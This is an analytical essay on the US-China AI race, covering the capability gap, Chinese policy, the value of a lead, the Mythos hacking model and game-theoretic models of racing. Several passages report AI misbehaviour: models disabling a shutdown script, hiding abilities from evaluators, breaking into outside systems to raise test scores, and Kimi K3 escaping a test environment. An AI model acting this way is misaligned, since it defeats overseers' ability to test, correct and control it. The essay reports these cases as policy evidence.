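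The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking. A company that copies a stronger model gets only the answers that model will give, and American companies block many requests for help with attacks. Because distillation requires a better model to copy, it can help a company keep up but is a poor way to get ahead.

American companies have begun to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble as a result. Tom's Hardware forecasts that these defences, together with the chip curbs, could push the lag to nine months. The latest measurement it cites, from Epoch, put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, but that was before Anthropic released a still stronger model.

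### A best estimate

At the end of November 2026, the best released Chinese models are probably about seven months behind the best released American ones in general ability, and very likely between four and ten. The seven-month estimate comes from Epoch's long-run average and its autumn reading. CAISI's summer result was slightly lower, but the gap looks larger when the newest American models are counted. An estimate of two to three months is too low unless one relies on tests that the developers chose themselves. There is only weak evidence that the gap is narrowing or widening, since the gap in hacking had narrowed by the summer but the autumn restrictions have hardly had time to affect a finished model. The range leaves out unreleased models, which could add several months to the American lead.

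## Is China trying to build superintelligence first?

China's seven-month lag behind the United States does not show how hard it is trying to reach superintelligence. The Chinese government seems mainly to want AI in every factory, hospital and office, running on Chinese chips. There is little sign that it is making an all-out effort to build superintelligence first. Several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. The government also wants them close behind the Americans, and it has pushed them to catch up when an American model alarmed it.

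### The plan to put AI everywhere

On 26 August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its "AI Plus" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The name copies "Internet Plus", a 2015 strategy for moving ordinary business online, in which AI was only the eleventh sub-item, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. The government wants new smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to be a "smart society" by 2035. None of these targets is about having the most capable model, and China could probably meet them with models a year behind the best.

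The plan also calls for research and for more data, computing power and talent. One of its six fields is science, which the translator David Cowhig (2026) notes includes automated research and development. Using AI and advancing it therefore overlap, but most of the follow-up has been about use. A later manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for 1,000 model enterprises.

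It is doubtful that China has got ahead in using AI. Figures released before a Shanghai conference in July 2026 put adoption in major Chinese industries above 80 per cent, according to Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). Independent surveys disagree. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three of them. A 2024 survey found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. McKinsey found the two regions level in March 2025. Microsoft, which counted people rather than organisations, found that 15 per cent of working-age Chinese and 26 per cent of working-age Americans were using AI in late 2025. The plan may be failing, but it is evidence of what the government wants.

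### Money and chips

The two countries also spend differently. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, cites estimates that American spending on data centres and computing will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. He attributes the spending to a contest among American companies to reach AGI. CSIS describes China's investments as narrower and leaning towards manufacturing and consumer products. The Chinese government tends to subsidise whole industries, and most of the competition for that support is local. This approach helps many companies sell cheap robots, but it is poorly suited to a crash programme.

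Low spending is weak evidence of what Beijing wants, however, because Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want and have less money to spend. Beijing also told them to hold off buying Nvidia's H200, which is stronger evidence. A government that thought superintelligence was two years away and that the winner would take everything would surely have had them buy every chip available. Xi Jinping's drive for self-sufficiency makes more sense as preparation for a long competition. That drive could still put China at the frontier in the 2030s, and Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally.

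### Are the two countries running different races?

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, thinks so. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, published in July 2025, he and his co-author, Mitre, counted at least five races, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published six months later, Kahl predicted an "asymmetric" world in which American companies lead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and build AI into machines.

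This forecast is plausible, but it doesn't settle what China is trying to do, because a country short of chips would probably end up ahead in robots and behind in models whatever it wanted. Chan makes a stronger claim about China's aims. He describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they believe AI will transform the economy, but most of them are not organising their work around a machine that can do everything a person can. He compares this with China's earlier approach to computers and the internet.

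R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, agreed with Chan in the same discussion that "race" is too simple a word. But he thought racing was more deeply built into Chinese politics than American politics, where he saw it more as a justification people supply afterwards. If Edelman is right, China is competing very hard, mostly over who puts the technology to use.

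*Shooting the Suns*, an essay in The Ideas Letter on China's history with technology, finds a hint of the difference in the Chinese term for AGI, where the word for "general", *tongyong*, suggests something in wide use. This is weak evidence, since Chinese founders also use the English abbreviation "AGI" and mean much the same thing by it as Americans do.

### What the companies want

On 11 July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told his staff that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Plan", putting AGI ahead of short-term revenue. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, as translated in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. The plan includes having AI systems train themselves by competing with one another. A Chinese newspaper report, 可's *巨浪已来* (2026), adds that Tang wants to let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure environment,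 so that human engineers no longer limit how fast it improves. American researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the main worry of people who fear a permanent lead.

Other Chinese AI companies have stated goals similar to Z.ai's. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was a starting point and the goal was artificial superintelligence. The founder of MiniMax announced the day before Tang's letter that he would take no salary until AGI arrives.

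Founders have reasons to talk like this. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, and both letters appeared as restrictions on selling their shares were expiring. Tang also promised to put resources on the order of ten billion yuan (roughly $1.4 billion) into understanding how models reach their decisions. In March, the platform through which Z.ai sells access to its models was bringing in 1.7 billion yuan a year, according to 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), so he would need a great deal of investors' money to keep that promise. But founders don't need to write a plan for self-improving AI to please shareholders, and Z.ai's models are good enough that the plan deserves attention.

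The Chinese government has at times pushed companies towards the frontier. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws automatically, Chinese officials were alarmed and pressed domestic companies to match it, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). Z.ai claimed in August that it had matched Mythos. This is the best public evidence that Beijing cares about the frontier for its own sake, though it concerns one capability that threatened China directly.

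Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out the official position in an article on 13 September 2026. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition". In a single sentence, he calls for mobilising the whole nation's resources, self-reliance and "an application-oriented approach". Americans can quote that sentence as evidence for or against a Chinese dash for superintelligence. Chen seems to mean all of it, and to want China to become strong in AI largely so that it can put the technology to use.

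Some engineers at the leading Chinese companies see no reason to slow down yet. They told the Journal that they were still months or more behind and that an existential threat seemed remote. Zilan Qian, the researcher who doubted that talent or electricity would put China ahead of the United States, told the Journal that people in American companies may see more dangerous things because progress is faster there. If so, Chinese engineers may become more worried as they catch up, but by then their models would be more dangerous too.

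### What officials say about losing control

Chinese authorities have written about loss of control for two years. In September 2024 a standards committee under the country's internet regulator published an AI safety framework. In it, the committee acknowledged that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

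TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, describes dangers that also worry American safety researchers. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement and asks whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. The committee also cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, concealed their abilities from evaluators, or broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores.

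The framework also makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips as a risk to AI safety. Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control" and jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about the American chip rules.

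In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and continued chip curbs on China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that a day later the ministry called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". These positions are compatible, because Chinese officials can believe both that AI is dangerous and that an American who wants to slow everyone down while withholding chips from China is trying to win.

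In his article, Chen worries chiefly about political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. For him, a flood of machine-written propaganda that weakens the Communist Party is already a national security emergency.

### Do these texts bind anyone?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is only guidance so far, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking a law on loss of control. The framework's stated purpose is to build consensus and improve the ability to deal with risks, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement from the state news agency Xinhua.

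In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued more specific rules for AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from an agent's bad behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. But a requirement to improve is hard to enforce without a threshold. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the world's first, according to a researcher quoted in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Developers may hire outsiders to assess their models, but China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated.

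The Chinese government already makes AI companies censor their chatbots, so the weakness of its rules on loss of control reflects its priorities more than a lack of power. Loss of control is no longer a theoretical problem for Chinese models either. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Why a fast follower speeds up when the leader does

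A fast follower lets someone else find out what works, then does the same thing quickly and more cheaply. It avoids the leader's failed experiments, and in AI it can also train on the answers of the leader's models, which is called distillation. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said that once somebody has proved something can be done, Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within months. He said they are much less willing to work on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists.

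A simple model shows why this matters. Let *A* be the capability of the best American model and *F* that of the best Chinese one. Suppose that Chinese companies would gain *s* points a year by their own research, and that copying adds a further gain in proportion to the gap, at a rate *k*:

d*F*/d*t* = *s* + *k*(*A* − *F*)

If the American frontier rises at a steady rate *g*, faster than *s*, the gap settles at (*g* − *s*)/*k* points, and from then on the Chinese frontier also rises at *g*.

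On Epoch AI's index the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag is about eight points. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies could gain six points a year on their own, which makes *k* equal to 1. If American companies sped up to 20 points a year, Chinese companies would eventually be gaining 20 as well. They would then be 14 points behind, but at the faster pace that is a lag of just over eight months, up from seven. American companies would have gained about six weeks of lead, and both countries would be approaching any dangerous capability faster.

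The model also gives a rough idea of what would happen if the American frontier stood still. The answer depends heavily on *s*:

| Chinese progress without a leader (points a year) | Time to draw level | Speed after that (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never quite | 0 |
| 6 | About 10 months | 6 |
| 12 | About 7 months | 12 |

Nobody has measured *s*. Yao's remarks suggest that it is well below the American rate, at least for new ideas, while Tang clearly intends to raise it. The value of *k* can also change, because American companies are making their models harder to copy and a follower without enough chips may be unable to use what it has learned. But the table shows why two people who both call China a fast follower can disagree about what it would do if the Americans stopped.

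Fear can also speed up a follower. Mythos gave Chinese companies something to imitate and gave their government a reason to insist that they do so. This is the security dilemma, which would operate even if American companies prevented all copying.

"Fast follower" is a better description of what Chinese companies have done than of what they want. Yao regards the inability to lead a new approach as perhaps the main problem China still has to solve. Chinese companies may be following because they lack the chips and the appetite for risk to lead, in which case they would try to lead once they could.

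### What would show that China had changed course?

Outsiders don't know what the leadership has privately ordered, what Chinese companies have built but not released, or how many chips the armed forces and security services control. A secret superintelligence project could exist despite everything Beijing has published. The public record is evidence against a large project, which would have to compete with commercial companies for scarce chips and engineers, but it doesn't rule one out.

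The clearest sign of a change would be in chip policy. If Beijing stopped protecting domestic chipmakers and told companies to buy every advanced American chip they could get, it would be putting speed ahead of self-reliance. It would be even more worrying if the government took chips away from companies that serve customers and gave them to one or two laboratories for training. It would also be significant if official targets changed from how many people use models to what the models can do. If the leading companies stopped publishing their models, the reason would be harder to interpret, since they might be trying to make money or to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

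Such a change could come quickly. According to The Ideas Letter, the American-led war against Iraq in 1991 showed Chinese commanders that their forces were decades behind, and China's leaders ordered the development of a high-tech military. A sudden American advance in AI might have the same effect, especially if Chinese leaders concluded that they could no longer catch up by following the American lead.

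## What would a country lose by falling behind?

American officials say the United States would lose nearly everything if China won the AI race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. In terms of the inequality *p* × *L* > *C*, he is claiming that *L*, the loss from being behind, is almost unlimited. If he is right, nearly any sacrifice is justified to stay ahead.

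The best argument for a loss on that scale is that AI capable of doing research could give its owner decades' worth of weapons development in a few years. The argument is coherent, but it depends on AI progress becoming much faster than it is now. There is better evidence for a smaller loss, in which a rival with the best hacking model could break into many computers before anyone fixed their security flaws.

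### What officials say

In April Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. In May he told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. On 14 September President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*.

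None of these statements explains how the loss would come about, and each served another purpose. Trump was attacking opponents of data centres, Sacks was arguing against regulation, and Bessent has used China to argue against a pause. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument as early as 2018, as Transformer recounts. Testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The claim could still be true, and other people have argued for it in much more detail.

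### The argument from military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case most fully in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He starts from AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers. He argues that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated researchers, each smarter than the best human researcher, and could do decades of military research very quickly.

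Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the technological gap at 20 to 30 years, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

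The obvious objection to the comparison with Iraq is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that the leading country could eliminate its rival's nuclear deterrent by using better sensors to find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

His figures can take us a little further. He imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, which means research at a little over ten times the normal speed. If the leader works at *m* times the normal speed for *T* years while the follower works at the normal speed, the gap between them grows to

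(*m* − 1) × *T* years of ordinary progress.

With *m* at 10, a three-year lead produces a gap of 27 years, similar to the gap in the Gulf War. A seven-month lead, about the size of the present one, produces a gap of only five years. To turn seven months into 25 years, the leader would have to do research at more than forty times the normal speed. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves explosively, but a ten-fold speed-up wouldn't be enough. The formula also counts inventions, which don't help an army until someone builds the weapons.

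Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead gives a country time to work on safety, which should appeal to people who are afraid of AI. A country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for six months at a dangerous moment, check that it could control its systems, and still be in front. Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down by no more than the American lead is a plan for using that time. The argument is a good one if the leader does use the time for safety, but it doesn't support using the whole lead to get further ahead.

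### Anthropic's target

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) calls for a more detailed goal, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company hopes to secure it by tightening chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad. With that lead, if an American company made a breakthrough in 2028, China would not have its own version until 2029 or 2030. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese government puts them to use faster than Americans do, and its hackers have got further into American infrastructure.

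The gap today is roughly a few months, so Anthropic would count a failure to widen it, and not only China pulling ahead, as a serious loss. This is partly because it thinks an army can field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". The Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with hacking.

The company also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. By its count, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI, the American government's testing centre, used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. If the best model in the world had safeguards that weak and anyone could download it, terrorists and criminals would have it too. That would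 be a real loss, even without superintelligence. But a Chinese company that was seven months behind could still cause it, so an American lead would only delay it.

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would profit from measures that hold them back, but its account of the contest is more moderate than Trump's. The company describes a continuing struggle for advantage with no finish line. That makes it harder to see why the next two years should matter so much, unless a lead gained now would keep growing.

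### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's main example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but it is extremely good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. It found a 27-year-old bug in open-source code that is used worldwide and that experts thought was secure. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who also advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that it was by far the best automated system ever made for this work.

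A government that alone had such a model could search the software that runs its rival's power stations, telephone networks and weapons, and find ways in that the defenders didn't know existed. It could steal secrets at once, or leave hidden access to use in a crisis. China might be well placed to do this if one of its companies built such a model first, because Chinese law requires technology companies to report software flaws to the state. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and a sharp critic of Anthropic, grants that this argument has some merit. But in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* he cites a study that found the law vague about who must report, and questioned whether the ministry in charge could handle the volume of reports.

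The advantage would fade as defenders found the same flaws. In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Mieke Eoyang, a former senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, writes that models like Mythos also help defenders, so attackers can no longer count on keeping the access they have. She is right that a flaw stops being useful once people have fixed it, but not everybody installs the fix, and operators of old industrial equipment are likely to be among the slowest.

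Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, added a note to her article pointing out that nobody knows whether a 2027 model will be able to create weaknesses that a 2026 model can't find. If it can, the leader could keep breaking into systems even after everyone else had caught up with its previous model. If it can't, a country six months behind could use the older model to repair most of the damage.

People expected the monopoly to be short. In May Sacks said that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. In June Tang Jie of Z.ai told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of the year, as ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reported. By those forecasts, the American monopoly would last seven to nine months from April. On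 30 June *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported that a Chinese model already rivalled Mythos at spotting flaws. But in the British and American tests three weeks later, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at exploiting flaws in a browser. Spotting a flaw is easier than exploiting it, which may explain part of the difference.

The United States did not come to dominate China in those months. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because Anthropic gave the model to people who wanted to fix software, and a secret attack might not have been discovered. Even so, a few months of sole access to Mythos looks much more like a chance to spy and sabotage than a victory like the Gulf War.

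### What is a lead of six and a half months worth?

One way to measure AI progress is by the length of the tasks a model can do, counted in the time a skilled person would need for them. If that length doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

factor = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

80,000 Hours reports a lead of 6.5 months. That is a factor of about 3 at one doubling every four months, or about 1.9 at one doubling every seven months.

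| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 24 months | 10.8 | 64 |

The table helps explain the appeal of Anthropic's target. At the faster rate, widening the gap from 6.5 months to 24 raises the factor from 3 to 64.

But these factors do not measure military power. Suppose the best Chinese model can do ten-hour tasks and the best American one can do thirty-hour tasks, a factor of 3. Both can write a convincing fake email, so the American lead gives no military advantage there. If breaking into a network takes twenty hours, only the American model can do it, and the advantage could be enormous. If it takes three hundred hours, neither can, and the lead again gives no advantage. The factor also excludes how many copies of the model each country can run, how well the other side defends itself, and whether each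 country has drones for its model to fly.

### From a better model to a stronger army

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on education and AI, raises the same problem about the whole debate. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on, and that it needs competitive cyber defences and weapons. But he objects that people who warn of a Chinese "lead" seldom say what China would be leading in. A lead would matter if it brought a particular ability that changed what one side could do to the other, such as cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. It would also matter whether the ability worked outside a test, whether the other side could counter it, and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

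Ding disputes Anthropic's claim about weeks. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. He traces the "weeks" to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing equipment has shrunk to weeks.

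They are probably right about different things. An army that already has drones can load better software onto them in weeks, and a hacking model needs no factory. Reorganising a military around AI will take much longer. A sudden Chinese lead would therefore be most dangerous in hacking, which is also where the evidence from Mythos is strongest.

The United States might fall behind militarily even if China only drew level in AI. Amodei argued in 2025 that, with equally good AI, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and draw on its large industrial base. Ding answers that China is slow to adopt new technology, and that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. But cloud use is a poor guide to drone production. China leads in industrial robots and could probably build a lot of drones, and better American models would only partly make up for that.

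### Does a small lead grow?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 existed, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most technologies have no winner. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but it didn't change the balance of power, and every developed country now has it. Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country without them has only ordinary bombs, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. When America built stealth bombers, by contrast, its enemies had planes that were somewhat easier to see. He expects AI to be like the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI.

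Even a monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the United States less control than one might expect. No other country had the bomb from 1945 until 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin during those years.

Alexander made one exception, for AI that improves itself so fast that China could go overnight from being six months ahead to having fusion power and starships. He was sceptical, because he thought a shortage of computing power would usually hold AI back. Anthropic thinks a milder version is already under way. More chips let a company run more experiments and find better methods, and models increasingly do the research themselves. In its view, an advantage in computing power therefore "compounds" into a lasting lead.

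"Compounds" could mean either that each month of the lead matters more or that the lead gets longer. The first would happen if both countries followed the same accelerating path, with China staying 6.5 months behind. If automated research cut the doubling time from four months to one, a 6.5-month lead would be a factor of about 90, up from 3. For the lead to get longer, American companies would also have to move along the path faster than Chinese ones, and copying would have to stop helping the Chinese companies keep up.

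There is some evidence that research is speeding up. In September 2026 Amodei warned that progress was accelerating partly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He is in a good position to know, although he also runs a company that sells such systems. OpenAI has built a software product with no hand-written code. But the team of only three engineers had to turn their own jobs into designing the conditions under which the AI could work, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work. Ding concludes from this that larger organisations will need a long time to make such changes. This is a good point about armies but a weaker one about AI companies, which are small and have strong reasons to reorganise quickly.

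The size of the lead is better evidence, and so far it does not support Anthropic's theory that an advantage in chips compounds quickly. The lead has shown no clear trend since 2023, even though American companies had far more computing power throughout. It should have been widening if the theory were right. Distillation may be hiding the effect. If so, the lead should start to grow as American companies make their models harder to copy. If it is still about seven months at the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

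### Who would control it?

Many people who want America to stay ahead care less about the size of the gap than about which country leads. Past dictators have needed soldiers and police, who could refuse an order or join a revolt. Aschenbrenner fears that a ruler with superintelligence could replace them with obedient robots, have AI check every citizen for signs of disloyalty, and never lose power. A permanent dictatorship would be a terrible loss even without a war. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a scale that human officers could not manage alone.

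An American lead would do little to prevent this inside China, because a seven-month-old model is good enough for the government to watch its own citizens. The lead matters more for whether Beijing could impose its will on other countries or help their rulers repress their own people. Ding doubts that Chinese technology will make a government repressive if it isn't already, and compares this fear to the old hope that the internet would make China and Russia democratic.

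The danger extends to democracies too. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because it can correct its mistakes, and he admits he doesn't know what the right values are. But an American president with sole control of superintelligence could also become impossible to correct. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" in the same post in which he said that whoever wins AI wins. Aschenbrenner's reasoning therefore supports firm limits on what the winner can do, including when the winner is the United States.

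All of this assumes that somebody would control the AI. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control and then treating it as a weapon that China would control. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects may lose control of their AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they keep control. But Amodei also says that American companies are "carefully preventing" the same risks, and his case for an American lead depends heavily on their success.

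Alexander thinks many people contradict themselves when they dismiss worries about control because AI is just another technology, and then say that losing the race would be a catastrophe. If AI is just another technology, the country that comes second can usually catch up. A lead of a few months becomes decisive only if AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to test one version before the next arrives, and then the leading country might well lose control of it. Aschenbrenner accepts this danger and hopes that a two-year lead would leave time to deal with it. With a lead of about seven months, the rapid progress that would make *L* enormous would also make *C* enormous.

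## When does racing leave both sides worse off?

Racing leaves both countries worse off when the danger they create together outweighs what either can expect to gain. They may race anyway because each fears being the only one to hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when two sensible governments are stuck in a race and when they would stop if they trusted each other. In the simplest models, which of these situations they are in depends largely on how likely they think a disaster is.

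### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, to RAND, where the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes after a rabbit.

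People who say America can't stop because China won't are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects that case.

Suppose two equally matched countries each choose whether to race or hold, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both hold, each gets 0.5. A winner gets 1 and a loser gets −1, so an even race is worth 0 on average. If there is a disaster, both get −4 instead. Let *p* now stand for the chance of disaster if one country races, and *q* for the chance if both do. A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, so it can expect 1 − 5*p*, and the one that holds can expect −1 − 3*p*. If both race, each can expect −4*q*.

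| Chance of disaster | Both hold | You race, rival holds | You hold, rival races | Both race | Your better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.15 | −0.4 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| *p* = 0.20, *q* = 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.6 | −1.2 | Do whatever the rival does |
| *p* = 0.20, *q* = 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.6 | −2 | Hold, whatever the rival does |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get −0.4 each, when they could have had 0.5 each by holding. A promise to hold wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

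The middle row is a stag hunt. A country that is sure its rival will hold gets 0.5 by holding and 0 by racing, so it holds. If it expects its rival to race, it races too, because racing gets it −1.2 and holding gets it −1.6. There are two Nash equilibria, one where both countries hold and one where both race, meaning neither country can do better by changing course alone.

In the bottom row, a second racer makes disaster so likely that a country whose rival is racing would be worse off joining in than letting the rival win, though its position is terrible either way.

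Only the risk differs between rows, while the prize and the loss from disaster stay the same. The game the two governments are playing therefore depends on what they believe about the risk. With these values, racing against a country that holds stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches 10 per cent.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, derives a similar threshold. The post gives mutual restraint a value of zero. If disaster is *r* times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at

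*p* = 1 / (1 + *r*).

Someone who thinks disaster is as bad as winning is good should race against a restrained rival until the risk of disaster reaches 50 per cent. If they think disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and at ninety-nine times it is 1 per cent. The author finds ninety-nine plausible, since disaster would mean people losing control of the future and probably dying out.

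The table also assumes that two racers are more dangerous than one. If two separate projects each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. Haste probably adds to that risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the standard argument that AGI is easier to build without regard for safety, so a race would take time and money away from safety research. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes.

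### If losing were far worse

Scott Bessent's claim that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins implies that losing is much worse than −1. If losing is as bad as a disaster, at −4, an even race is worth −1.5 on average before counting the risk of disaster.

The top row remains a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, a country that trusts its rival to hold should still hold, because a worse defeat doesn't raise the payoff from racing alone. But with losing at −4 instead of −1, it should hold only if it thinks its rival is at least 78 per cent likely to do the same, up from 44 per cent. The bottom row, where holding used to be best whatever the rival did, becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of 71 per cent.

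This assumes that nobody wins if both countries hold. In the RAND model by Abraham and her colleagues, somebody will certainly build AGI instead, and countries choose only between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose that speeding up raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. It will speed up against a cautious rival if the expected harm from the added danger is less than a fifth of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. That difference grows as second place gets worse, so fear of losing gives each country a reason to cheat even on a rival it trusts.

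Other things being equal, an agreement to slow down is harder to sustain than an agreement to stop, because under a slowdown each side still expects to lose about half the time. But governments might find it much easier to agree to slow down.

### How careful would the racers be?

Countries can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

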